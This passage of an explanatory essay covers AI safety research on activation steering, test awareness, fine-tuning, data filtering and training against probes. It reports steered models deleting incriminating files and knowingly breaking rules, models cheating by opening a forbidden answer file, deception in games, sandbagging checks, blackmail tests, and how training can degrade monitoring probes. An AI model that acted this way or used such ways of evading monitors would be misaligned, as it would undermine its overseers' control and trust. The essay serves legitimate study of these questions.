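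Anthropic offers two readings of the Opus 4.6 result. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in deployment than the tests suggest. Or wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, so that it would also wonder this about a real attempt at misuse. If so, steering removes a suspicion that the deployed model would still have, and makes the model look worse than it is. The blogger thezvi says in *Claude Opus 4.6* that this shouldn't be very hard to test.

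One way to find out would be to measure how often the model suspects a test during real attempts at misuse. The coding sessions Anthropic examined for Mythos Preview don't establish that rate, because they were mostly ordinary work. Anthropic notes that the rate might be higher when more is at stake.

### What else could raise misbehaviour?

If steering makes a model misbehave more, it may have removed the model's belief that it was being tested, as the researchers intended. But it may instead have directly weakened the effects of safety training, or disrupted the model so much that it no longer thought about consequences.

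Steering could weaken good conduct directly, since Li and colleagues found that vectors for apparently unrelated traits can overlap with the refusal direction. Anthropic acknowledges that its vectors for Sonnet 4.5 might mix awareness of tests with good conduct, but thinks this unlikely, partly because the prompts used to make them don't mention good or bad behaviour. This reason is weaker for Mythos Preview, because one of its vectors came from descriptions of an agent that behaves differently depending on whether anyone is watching, and these describe conduct as well as awareness.

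Disruption from steering can be hard to recognise, as one of Anthropic's examples from Sonnet 4.5 shows. The unsteered model refused to delete incriminating files and didn't mention a test. When Anthropic inhibited a vector, the model did its routine tasks and then deleted the files, without any reasoning about whether it should. Anthropic says that unspoken awareness of being tested may have been holding the model back, but also that steering may have put it in a mode of taking every available action, or made it reason less well.

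In another example, the steered model wrote that using certain data would break the rules, then used the data anyway. It had not forgotten the rule, but it could have broken it either because it no longer suspected a test or because its restraint had weakened. The remark is consistent with both explanations.

#### Telling the explanations apart

Researchers can test the same steering in scenarios that the model doesn't recognise as tests. Steering that only removes the model's belief that it is being tested should have no effect there, but steering that weakens safety training or disrupts the model generally should still change its behaviour.

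Suppose a model answers customers' emails curtly in 5% of cases when it suspects a test and in 20% of cases when it doesn't. A random vector adds 3 percentage points to both figures through disruption. These invented numbers show what an awareness vector of the same size might do:

| Condition | Curt replies when it suspects a test | Curt replies when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 5% | 20% |
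| Random vector | 8% | 23% |
| Awareness vector, if it removes the belief | 23% | 23% |
| Awareness vector, if it makes the model less polite | 23% | 38% |

A researcher who looked only at suspected tests would get 23% from the awareness vector in both cases, and the random vector would not help her tell the cases apart. She can do that with the last column, which shows the results for emails the model does not suspect. For the comparison to be fair, the two sets of emails should be alike apart from the suspicion, and she needs to be confident that the model doesn't suspect the second set.

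When Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 for sycophancy and for helping a developer mislead users, the model didn't noticeably mention being in a test. Inhibiting several of the vectors for test awareness still made its scores worse, but inhibiting others improved them, and random vectors sometimes changed them by similar amounts. Unspoken awareness could explain some of these changes, but because they went in both directions, they look more like disruption from the steering. Anthropic concluded that awareness was unlikely to have a severe effect on these tests.

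A researcher could test whether steering weakens refusal directly by removing the part of the awareness vector that lies along the refusal direction, as Li and colleagues did with other traits, and checking whether misbehaviour still rises. She could also ask the steered model whether an action would do harm, as Zhao and colleagues did. If it now answers that a plainly harmful action would do no harm, steering has changed more than its belief about whether it is being tested.

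An evaluator can check whether steering has disrupted a model by testing whether it still does well at tasks unrelated to conduct. In Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, inhibiting awareness of being tested had no significant effect on scores on multiple-choice questions about laboratory biology. Anthropic ran these tests mainly to find out whether the models were deliberately underperforming, but the results are also evidence against severe disruption. They can't rule out worse performance in longer tasks, where a model has to notice an ethical problem among many routine instructions.

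### What if nothing changes?

If a model still behaves well after steering, it may simply be well behaved, or the steering may have failed and the model kept treating the scenario as a test.

Opus 4.6's misbehaviour stayed near zero under steering in three tests where it acted as an agent in a workplace, including one that tempts it to commit blackmail. In the blackmail test, steering almost completely stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested. Anthropic also used another tool to interpret the model's activations and look for unspoken awareness of the test. Steering had substantially reduced the rate of this awareness, but it was still fairly high. The model's good behaviour in the blackmail test is therefore weak evidence of what it would do if it did not suspect a test.

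But it is unclear how much awareness remained. The tool examined 50 tokens from each run, and Anthropic counted the run as aware if any of them suggested awareness. If the tool raised a false alarm on 1% of tokens, and the alarms were independent, about 39% of unaware runs would count as aware. Running the same measurement on ordinary work would show how many alarms to expect.

The measurement also has to be independent of the intervention. If a researcher ablates a direction and then measures awareness along that same direction at the same layer, she will always find zero, even if the model still represents awareness elsewhere.

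She should also use the same vector at the same strength on a model whose behaviour is known to depend on whether it thinks it is being tested, such as the one with two ways of ending a letter. If the vector changes the ending there, she has more reason to trust a null result elsewhere, although success in one model doesn't guarantee success in another. This check matters more if larger models prove harder to steer or better at recovering from steering, as *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* warns that they may.

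Even if steering stops a model from thinking it is being tested, too few runs can miss rare misbehaviour. If a model never misbehaves in 50 independent runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true rate of misbehaviour is still nearly 6%. A widely used model may meet similar situations many thousands of times, so even a rate far too low for this test to detect would matter.

Anthropic concludes from the Sonnet 4.5 experiments that tests need to be more realistic. If the model couldn't distinguish a test from real work, researchers wouldn't need to use steering to remove its belief that it is being tested, and its activations would stay as they are in ordinary use.

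## Is steering a makeshift compared with training the behaviour directly?

If a developer wants an honest or formal model, it could train the model to be honest or formal instead of steering it every time it runs. Nina Panickssery, first author of the paper on steering Llama 2, made this criticism in 2025, writing that papers on steering often make her cringe at their naivety. A developer trains a model at great expense and then adjusts its activations by hand, using a rule of thumb, when it could have found better data or changed the reward. In AI, general methods that learn from more data and computation have tended to overtake hand-designed ones, and steering looks like a return to hand design.

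Panickssery criticises steering as a way to control a model in production. She exempts red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and experiments that test causal claims about a model's internals. In those cases the researcher wants a temporary change, and retraining the model would defeat the purpose.

### Three charges against steering

Panickssery's own criticism is that steering is crude. An ordinary steering vector pushes the model the same way on every prompt, and researchers often compute it from a few hundred examples. Training can adjust millions of parameters across many kinds of prompt, so it has more chances to correct cases where a single vector shifts behaviour the wrong way or causes side effects.

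One could also object that steering is easy to undo. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave the vector out or add another that cancels it. The developer can make this slightly harder by storing the vector in a bias term, a set of numbers that a layer adds to its output whatever the input. But people can also undo training, as Arditi and colleagues showed by disabling refusal with a single direction. Leaving out a vector takes less effort, so the objection has some force for open-weight models, but little for a model that a company runs itself.

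People can also object that steering treats a symptom. It leaves the parameters that produced the unwanted behaviour unchanged, so the behaviour can return when the vector is absent or doesn't work on a particular prompt. This seems the most serious objection for safety, since a developer might wrongly believe the fault was fixed. But fine-tuning can have the same problem. When Zhao and colleagues trained models to accept harmful requests, the models' internal signs of harm and refusal hardly changed.

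### Why better training may not be enough

One reader answered Panickssery that developers don't always get what they train for. For example, if a developer rewards a model for polite letters and the people rating them happen to like compliments, the model may learn to flatter. Flattery would score just as well in training but go wrong in a letter of complaint. Better data would help if the developer knew about the problem. However, a vector computed from the same letters could pick up flattery too, so the reply doesn't show that steering would succeed where training fails.

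Another reply, from Panickssery herself, is that a model develops its own representations of many concepts during training, and some changes may be easier to express in those terms than through examples or instructions. A reader asked whether this applies to vectors from contrasting prompts, since the researcher still has to write the prompts. Panickssery suggested that such a vector might still match one of the model's own concepts more closely than fine-tuning on the same prompts would, because a vector has far fewer adjustable numbers and so is less able to fit accidental details. She had not checked the evidence for this.

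A third reason to steer is speed. A developer can add a vector to a model already in use without waiting to retrain it, and perhaps without knowing what caused the fault.

### A steering vector and a rank-one update

The contrast between steering and training is less sharp than the criticism suggests. Developers often fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the model's weight matrices, the tables of numbers that multiply its activations, and trains a small addition to each. In the smallest version, called rank one, the addition consists of two vectors, a and b. For an activation x,

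a rank-one update adds (a·x)b

steering adds αv

The update and the steering vector both push along one fixed direction, but only the update's push varies in size with x.

Take b = v = (3, 4, 0), the formality vector from the first example, with α = 1 and a = (0, 0, 0.5). Suppose the third number in the activation is high for business emails and zero for poems.

| Text | x | Rank-one update adds | Steering adds |
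|---|---|---|---|
| Business email | (2, 1, 2) | (3, 4, 0) | (3, 4, 0) |
| Another business email | (1, 1, 4) | (6, 8, 0) | (3, 4, 0) |
| Poem | (2, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (3, 4, 0) |

The update leaves the poem alone, but the steering vector pushes it towards formality as well.

In practice, a rank-one update can come very close to a steering vector, because language models tend to have a few directions along which every activation has a large and nearly constant component. If a points along one of these, then a·x is almost the same for every input, so the update adds nearly the same vector each time. However, a single steering vector can't imitate an update that treats emails and poems differently.

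Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, measured how much of LoRA's effect comes from adding the same shift for every input. They trained LoRA updates on 17 tasks in 18 models, then separated each update's contribution into its average over all inputs and a remainder that varied with the input. With only the average, the models kept 85% of their improvement.

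The researchers then directly trained a constant vector at every layer. Models with these vectors averaged 74.6% accuracy, compared with 74.5% for LoRA and 62.0% for the unmodified models. In one small Qwen model, the vectors had about 40,000 trainable numbers in total and LoRA had 9.2 million.

Gröger and colleagues also report that LoRA moved different inputs in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to the shared push. But LoRA updates with random weights reached 0.84, so much of the similarity probably comes from what all activations have in common rather than from anything the model learned. When the researchers removed this shared push, the models still kept between 61% and 84% of the improvement, depending on the method of removal.

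A constant push also worked less well when the model had to learn something arbitrary. The average alone kept 92% of LoRA's gain on simple rules such as repeating the last word of the input, but only 74% on invented ones such as a letter cipher. This fits the idea that a push mostly selects abilities a model already has.

These results are evidence against the objection that a constant vector is too crude to do what fine-tuning does, at least on tasks like these. They also suggest that if steering treats only symptoms, so does light fine-tuning, which seems to work largely by shifting activations in a similar way. But Gröger and colleagues trained their vectors on labelled answers and used one at every layer, advantages that an ordinary difference-in-means vector lacks.

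### AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and steering on the same 500 concepts. The concepts were short descriptions of sparse autoencoder features in two Gemma 2 models, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and another model wrote 144 training examples for each. The Gemma models then had to answer ordinary instructions while bringing in the concept.

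An automatic judge gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so one low score reduces it sharply. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but 2, 2 and 0 give 0. For each steering method, the researchers chose the best strength for each concept on half the instructions and tested it on the other half.

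| Method | 2B model | 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by another model | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT (trained edits to activations) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Fine-tuning all parameters | 0.68 | – |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 (trained steering vector) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference in means | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |

These figures average the two layers tested in each model. Full fine-tuning covers only 20 concepts in the smaller model.

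The plain difference in means did badly at steering, although it was among the best methods for detecting a concept in text. ReFT-r1 also steers by adding a vector at one layer, but it learns the direction from examples. It scored more than twice as high, so a large part of the gap comes from how researchers find the vector. But another method that learned a vector from the same examples averaged only 0.03, so training the vector doesn't guarantee success.

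Wu and colleagues count LoReFT as fine-tuning, but it edits activations and leaves the model's original parameters unchanged, so its good result isn't clear evidence that training works better than steering. The fine-tuning methods also learned each concept from only the 72 examples that showed it, far fewer than a developer would use to train an important behaviour.

Prompting had a clear lead only in the larger model, and tied with LoReFT in the smaller one. A model that follows instructions better benefits more from a prompt, whereas the steering methods scored about the same in both models.

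#### Later results

Several newer methods have narrowed the gap by making the intervention depend on the input. *HyperSteer* (2025) trains a second network to produce a separate vector for each prompt and concept, and its performance approached that of prompting on concepts included in its training.

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, found that instructing a model to be sycophantic changed its activations a lot at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering pushes every token equally. They trained a method that keeps one direction but sets the strength at each token from that token's activation, much as a rank-one update does. It did better than earlier steering methods, and they report that it compares favourably with prompting on AxBench.

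*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) presents a method that beat every other steering method in all 12 settings. Prompting was still best on AxBench, but the new method beat it in all three models on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion. This agrees with Bas and Novak's finding that steering does relatively well on traits and badly on specific people.

The choice of concepts therefore matters a lot. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) criticises AxBench's concepts for often being too fine-grained and for not being organised by subject or level. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that many of their descriptions concern particular words instead of broader ideas, and that this may have hurt the sparse autoencoders' performance. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the low ranking of sparse autoencoders and argues that they can outperform simple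 baselines.

AxBench's ranking therefore no longer reflects what the best steering methods can do. It still holds for the plain difference in means, which many of the experiments on refusal and test awareness use.

### The dispute over sycophancy

Alex Turner, the first author of the Activation Addition paper, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagreed about whether steering adds anything to fine-tuning. In an early experiment, steering had made Llama 2 less sycophantic, and Turner said the reduction went beyond what Meta's fine-tuning had achieved. Greenblatt asked how anyone could know that fine-tuning couldn't do the same. He guessed that Meta hadn't trained against obvious sycophancy, and that such training would remove it.

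Turner, Panickssery and others then tested both methods with the same multiple-choice questions. They computed a vector from the pairs of answers, fine-tuned the model to choose one answer from each pair, and checked how sycophantic the model was when it gave open-ended answers. The fine-tuned models chose the intended answer on more than 95% of new multiple-choice questions, so they had learned the task they were trained on.

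Steering and fine-tuning each reduced sycophancy in free text to about zero. When the researchers tried to increase sycophancy instead, steering had a further effect on top of fine-tuning. Turner's summary claimed that steering outperformed fine-tuning in both directions, but a reader objected that the results on reducing sycophancy supported Greenblatt. Turner replied that he had predicted only that the benefits would add up, and that this couldn't be tested because there was no sycophancy left to remove. His reply is fair, but the result still gives no evidence that steering reduces sycophancy more than fine-tuning can.

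Turner expected steering to add to the effect of fine-tuning. Once a model gives nearly all its probability to the right letter, more fine-tuning on that letter has almost nothing to correct, but the model's activations after the two letters still differ, so a vector computed from them can push the model further. Greenblatt questioned the comparison because a developer who cares about free text can train on it directly, instead of training on letters and hoping that the effect carries over.

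By then Greenblatt accepted that steering can sometimes get more from a few examples than ordinary fine-tuning can. But he doubted that it would add much after well-tuned training on plenty of good demonstrations, followed by reinforcement learning.

Turner and Mark Kurzeja later tried steering on Google's Gemini 1.5 models, using a vector trained on 256 questions from TruthfulQA. In the first version of the smaller model, the vector raised accuracy by 16 percentage points. Putting the same questions in the prompt raised it by 4 points, and LoRA fine-tuning raised it by 17.8.

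Google then updated the models, and the advantage over prompting disappeared. Accuracy was 75% without steering, 92.6% with the vector, 95% with the examples in the prompt and at least 95% with LoRA. Turner and Kurzeja concluded that the first version was poor at learning from examples in its prompt, which made steering look better than it was. They also came to doubt that TruthfulQA measures truthfulness well.

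Turner wrote that Greenblatt's scepticism had predicted this outcome better than his own view. The Gemini tests support Greenblatt's broader point that steering may look better only because the baseline is weak, but they don't settle the original question about sycophancy.

### One honesty vector for several kinds of dishonesty

A developer who needs to correct a model after release may not have time to retrain it. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) tests on Llama-3.3-70B and a Qwen model whether one vector can help regardless of what caused the problem.

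They wrote 50 scenarios in which the model has made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in some code, and the affected user asks about it. They gave the model two versions of the instructions, which differed only in whether the ending told it to report truthfully or to deflect. They then trained a probe on the activations from the two sets of answers to get the honesty direction, which was close to the difference between the sets' mean activations.

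The researchers used this direction in three ways. One adds the same vector everywhere. The other two act only on tokens whose component along the direction falls below a boundary, on the dishonest side. The target method moves these tokens to a fixed value, and the mirror method reflects them across the boundary. Suppose the boundary is 5, the target is 8 and the constant vector adds 6:

| Component before | Constant vector | Target method | Mirror method |
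|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 4.9 | 10.9 | 8 | 5.1 |
| 7 | 13 | 7 | 7 |

All three methods treat the clearly dishonest token alike. Only the mirror method makes a small change to the token just below the boundary. The constant vector also moves the token that was already honest.

That difference matters for ordinary tasks. In Llama, many tokens in neutral text lie near or below the honesty boundary. A judge compared each steered model's answers to everyday instructions with the unsteered model's answers. It preferred the mirror method's answers about 42% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss, and those of the constant vector and the target method about 9% of the time each.

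Herbster and colleagues then applied the same direction to dishonesty with other causes. They used it on MASK, a test that pushes models to lie about things they know, and in Among Us, a game in which impostors win by deceiving the other players. In the game, they steered only the impostors.

| Llama setting | Without steering | Target method | Mirror method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty on MASK | 53.6% | 81.2% | 75.5% |
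| Games won by the honest players | 49% | 95% | 80% |
| Honesty on MASK after fine-tuning on risky financial data | 46.2% | 79.4% | 74.6% |

Another benchmark uses models that have learned hidden habits they don't disclose when asked. An investigating agent found about 80% to 90% of these habits with this steering, and about 40% with the honesty steering that came with the benchmark.

These large effects came from a prompt, a game and fine-tuning. The game result is harder to interpret, because an impostor that plays badly also loses. The target method badly damaged Llama's ordinary answers, so the mirror method's 80% is better evidence that honesty, rather than bad play, explains the result.

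The result after fine-tuning bears most directly on the objection that steering treats only symptoms. The vector came from the original model and still worked after fine-tuning had changed the parameters. But the original model had scored only 56.3% on MASK, so steering raised honesty well above its earlier level rather than undoing the specific damage. It also left much of the other damage in place. Fine-tuning had raised the share of misaligned answers to general questions from zero to about 41%, and steering towards honesty lowered it only to 24% with the target method and 21% with the mirror method.

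An earlier study, by researchers at Anthropic in 2025, compared ways of making models more honest in five settings and found that fine-tuning did better than steering. Herbster and colleagues respond that steering reduced dishonesty on MASK by about 15% in that study, compared with 60% in theirs. They attribute the improvement to better training scenarios and a more careful choice of layer. Their main results do not include a model fine-tuned for honesty, so they show that steering can work much better than it did before, but not whether it can match training.

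The team estimates about a 60% chance that such a vector survives realistic fine-tuning, and about a 40% chance that it can run all the time without fresh calibration for each use. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* raises a longer-term problem. If each new generation of models needs a better steering method, a safety plan that relies on steering also relies on researchers finding that method in time.

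## Do safeguards built into the training data hold better?

Developers usually teach a model to refuse after it has learned what it is supposed to withhold, so anyone who downloads the model and disables refusal still has everything it learned. Developers could instead change the pretraining data, by leaving a subject out or adding examples of the behaviour they want.

### Never learned, or learned and suppressed

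Suppose two developers each want a model that can't explain how to make cheese. The first trains a model on ordinary web text and then teaches it to decline questions about cheese. The second deletes every document about cheesemaking before training. Neither model gives a recipe when asked, but someone who uses steering to suppress the first model's refusal may get a good one, because the parameters still hold the information. If she steers the second model the same way, she will get an invented recipe or none at all.

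The distinction is less clear in practice, because a filter will miss some documents, and a model trained on a lot of text about milk and bacteria may be able to infer part of the recipe. Researchers therefore have to measure how much of the filtered information a model lacks and how long the gap lasts.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) did this for biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text, varying only what a filter had removed. They targeted specialist knowledge that is fairly harmless in itself but serves as a proxy for knowledge relevant to biological threats, and measured it with a public multiple-choice test.

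Both filters first searched every document for about 6,000 specialist terms, and more than 90% of documents passed. The strong filter discarded all the flagged documents. The weak filter did the same for the first 500 billion tokens, but for the last 50 billion it sent the flagged documents to a small classifier, which kept about half of them. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed to train a model.

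| Training data | Target knowledge, multiple choice | Target knowledge, options scored separately | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |

For the third column, the researchers measured how probable the model found each answer separately, so that it couldn't compare the options. Guessing gives 25% in both formats. The filtered models scored close to 25% in this format and about 10 points above it when they saw all the options together, even though the researchers had dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. Those 10 points could reflect knowledge that the filter missed or skill at multiple-choice tests.

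Filtering hardly reduced general ability. The weak filter's apparent gain comes mostly from one benchmark, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, so it isn't good evidence that filtering improves a model.

#### How long the ignorance lasted

O'Brien and colleagues then tampered with the models to see whether the knowledge would come back. They compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training safeguard that trains a model to scramble its activations when a text involves the target subject.

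| Type of tampering | Filtered models | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on specialist text, up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens | Improved but stayed below the unfiltered model | Returned to the unfiltered level after a small amount |
| Further training on unrelated encyclopedia text | No improvement | Soon stopped working |
| Direct changes to activations | Improved in multiple choice but not when options were scored separately | Held better in multiple choice, less well in the other format |

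Earlier post-training safeguards had typically failed within several hundred steps, so filtering lasted more than ten times as long.

The second row is the clearest evidence for the distinction between unlearned and suppressed knowledge. Encyclopedia articles on other subjects can't teach a model specialist biology, so if training on them restores the answers, circuit breaking had left the knowledge in the parameters. The filtered models had no comparable knowledge to restore.

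The changes to activations are closest to steering. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that these changes made the models better at picking an option in general, since the gain disappeared when the models couldn't compare the options. As with steering past censorship, more correct answers don't by themselves show that an intervention has recovered knowledge.

In EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account by one of the organisations behind the study, the researchers call filtering tamper-resistant if a filtered model still performs worse than the unfiltered one after tampering. They don't expect filtering to withstand unlimited training on good material. The paper also concedes that 10,000 training steps is not many, since anyone who can run a hundred can probably run thousands. The researchers think good specialist text would be harder to get, though they say the relationship between the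 effort of assembling it and how well training on it works is poorly understood.

They also tried training the models on false documents about the subject, hoping to make relearning even harder. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and sometimes the models scored higher on the test.

#### Information in the prompt

A model can use a fact it never learned in training if someone puts it in the prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues used 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of scientific papers. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the abstracts, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when given them.

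Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstracts, so it complements filtering. But no combination of safeguards held when the researchers both trained the model further and supplied the information. The experiments cover only one subject and fairly small models that hadn't learned to follow instructions.

In autumn 2026, O'Brien wrote that the paper had been too optimistic and that filtering alone isn't enough for open-weight models. While working on it, he had thought that a model gave little extra help to someone who could already search for the relevant documents. He now considers this a mistake, because AI agents greatly speed up his own programming even though he knows how to program. If he is right, a model can help an expert who supplies all the facts, so keeping those facts out of its training data limits misuse less than he had thought.

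### Can a developer filter for honesty?

Filtering worked for specialist biology because only a small share of documents contain the relevant facts. But lying appears in novels, news reports and court judgments, and a model that had never read about it could hardly recognise a lie. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for dispositions, such as a tendency to write toxic text, which require no special facts. They tested models that other researchers had trained on text filtered to remove harmful content, and these didn't consistently resist tampering better than models trained on unfiltered text.

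Removing bad examples from the training data may even make a model harder to correct. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) compares models pretrained with different amounts of toxic text. Models trained on more of it recognised toxicity better, and their internal representation of toxicity overlapped less with other features. They wrote more toxic text at first, but methods applied after pretraining could reduce this more easily.

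Less overlap should make steering more precise, because subtracting a toxicity vector would change less of the model's other behaviour. The vector would presumably also be easier for someone else to add, so less overlap helps a developer who controls the model but does not defend against tampering.

The same experiments suggest that toxicity can become harder to steer if the pretraining data contain too much toxic text. They tested only toxicity, and the researchers leave open whether honesty or other traits behave the same way.

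### Adding examples of good behaviour

A developer who can't remove dishonesty from the training data can add more examples of good conduct. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn how to behave partly from what people write about AI. They pretrained four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% of invented documents, such as news articles, research papers and stories, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

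They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it situations with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own.

| Pretraining data | Bad choices on questions with matching documents | Bad choices on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
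| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The researchers had written thousands of documents around each question in the second column, so those results could mostly reflect practice. The third column is better evidence because its questions came from textbooks, and the researchers had written no documents for them. The good examples helped just as much on these questions, and the bad examples made no difference.

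Adding good examples also worked much better than removing discussion of AI. This makes sense if a model needs training examples that show both a temptation and a reason to resist it. Many of the added documents describe an AI that considers the bad action and decides against it, whereas the filtered model's training data contained very little about such decisions.

#### After post-training

All four models then received the same post-training on conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI made the bad choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. The difference therefore remained after post-training, although the model trained on text about well-behaved AI generally got slightly worse during it.

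Tice and colleagues think the decline happened because the safety examples in post-training mostly covered toxic content and dangerous requests, not deception or seeking power. But that means post-training barely touched the behaviour their test measures, so it's less surprising that the disposition survived. The comparison also doesn't show whether pretraining works better than post-training aimed at the same behaviour.

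After post-training, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI made fewer bad choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues link this to the work on toxic data, where early exposure also made a fault easier to correct. But in some of their other experiments, adding bad examples late in pretraining left the model worse even after post-training.

The good documents can be added late in pretraining. When the researchers added them only in the last 1%, the model made the bad choice 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% when the documents ran through all of pretraining. The method can therefore be used on an existing model with little extra training. A similarly small amount of text might also push the model toward the bad choice.

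The effect appears to be less durable than ignorance. The researchers report that it survives further training on harmless material, but it didn't protect the models from the kind of emergent misalignment that training on insecure code can cause. The good examples also lowered the average score on seven ability tests from 49% to between 45% and 47%. Pretraining was too expensive to repeat, so the researchers couldn't check how much of this was chance.

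Tice and colleagues had models choose between two written options because models of this size can't do long tasks well enough to test. In real work, nobody points out which decisions matter. The results show that pretraining text can change which action a model says it would take, but not how much of this carries over to what a more capable model does.

### Using steering vectors during training

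Researchers can also use steering vectors as part of training, although critics who call steering crude compare the two. In 2025, Chen and colleagues proposed training uses for persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits. A developer can use one to flag training examples that seem likely to teach a trait, or add it to the activations while the model trains.

Adding a trait's vector during training can keep the model from learning that trait. Suppose the training data are good letters that are also flattering, and that fitting them requires the component of the model's activations along a flattery vector to rise from 2 to 7. If the developer adds 5 units of flattery during training, the model can fit the letters without changing its parameters to become more flattering. When the developer stops adding the vector after training, the component goes back to about 2.

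Also in 2025, Casademunt and others proposed the reverse method, concept ablation. It removes a concept's direction from the activations during fine-tuning, so the model has to fit the data without using that concept.

#### When the data look innocent

Fel, Kowal and colleagues compared several methods of this kind in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026). They work at Goodfire, a company that develops and sells tools for interpreting models. One of their test cases was OLMo 3, an open-weight model that becomes more sycophantic when its developers train it on pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers measured sycophancy by how often the model changed its answer to a factual question after the user objected.

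An automatic judge found sycophancy in less than 1% of the training examples, and more often in the answers marked as worse. Removing 30,000 pairs that a sycophancy vector had flagged reduced sycophancy only slightly. The model seems to have learned it from the overall difference between the better and worse answers, because the stronger model that wrote most of the better ones is much more sycophantic than the weaker model that wrote the others. No single example shows that overall difference, so flagging individual examples can't do much about it.

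Adding the sycophancy vector during training worked better. The best method, however, was a penalty on how much the model relied on sycophancy when it ranked the two answers:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × average of (reliance)²

reliance = (change in the score per unit along the vector) × (component along the vector)

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. If an answer's score rises by 3 for each unit of sycophancy and the answer contains 2 units, the reliance is 6 and its square is 36. With this penalty, sycophancy stayed near its earlier level and the model kept nearly all the improvement in its other abilities. The method also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters.

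Training can reduce the product by lowering either number. If it lowers the 3, the model still represents sycophancy but stops rewarding it, which is what the developer wants. If it lowers the 2, the model stops representing sycophancy along this vector, so a developer can no longer monitor it there. In the OLMo experiment, a newly trained probe could still detect sycophancy perfectly, and the original vector was only slightly less accurate, with its AUROC falling from 0.98 to 0.93.

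#### When a concept moves

Removing a direction carries a similar risk. Suppose a model predicts better with a concept than without it. After the developer removes the concept's direction, the model makes more errors, and those errors are correlated with the concept. Each training step then writes a little of the concept into some other direction that the output already uses. In a simple linear model, Fel and colleagues show that just after the removal

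growth of the new encoding ≈ (how strongly the output reads the remaining directions) × (how much the concept helps prediction)

This is greater than zero whenever the concept is useful, so the concept starts to come back immediately. The developer can find and remove the new direction too, but has to do so faster than the model rebuilds the concept.

A concept can also survive in a form that no single direction captures. Suppose the activations for one kind of picture are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and those for another kind are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both kinds average (0, 0), so the difference in means is zero and gives no steering vector. But a later layer can still separate the two kinds by computing something like the product of the two numbers, which is 1 for the first kind and −1 for the second.

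Fel and colleagues studied an image model that was learning to classify birds while a method at one layer removed the average difference between land and water backgrounds. A new linear probe at that layer detected the background little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.59. A more flexible probe still scored above 0.98, and two layers later a linear probe could detect the background again. A developer who relied on the first linear probe would have wrongly concluded that the background information was gone.

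### Internal signals as rewards

In reinforcement learning, a developer can subtract a probe's reading from the model's reward. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* used probes as rewards to reduce hallucinations, and Fel and colleagues later tried the idea on cheating.

Researchers gave a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model number puzzles, along with a file it was told not to open because it contained the target number. With ordinary rewards, the model went from opening the file in about 15% of attempts to opening it in 100% within ten updates. When the researchers subtracted from the reward a cheating score computed from the model's activations, the model almost stopped opening the file and solved 96% to 98% of puzzles without it. Subtracting a score based on a random direction didn't help.

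The results carried over to chess puzzles, which the models had not trained on. The model trained with ordinary rewards opened a forbidden file of solutions 99% of the time, while those trained with the penalty did so at most 0.4% of the time. But "honest" has a narrow meaning here, because a model could also score well on the number puzzles by learning that the target was always the lowest value in the range given in the prompt.

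#### Training against the monitor

Training can lower a probe's reading by changing what the model writes or by changing the activations the probe measures. If researchers only subtract the reading from the reward, training mostly makes some outputs less likely. If they also let the training signal pass back through the probe, training can adjust the activations directly. The reading may then improve without a matching improvement in the model's behavior.

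In the number puzzles, the second method also stopped the cheating, but the original probe's accuracy at recognising cheating fell from 98% to 57%, where guessing would give 50%. With the first method, the probe's accuracy stayed between 87% and 90%. A new probe reached 97% or more with either method.

Fel and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained chat models to avoid harmful answers. The table gives their results for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

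| Training | Harmfulness of answers, from 0 to 1 | AUROC of the original probe | Safe requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
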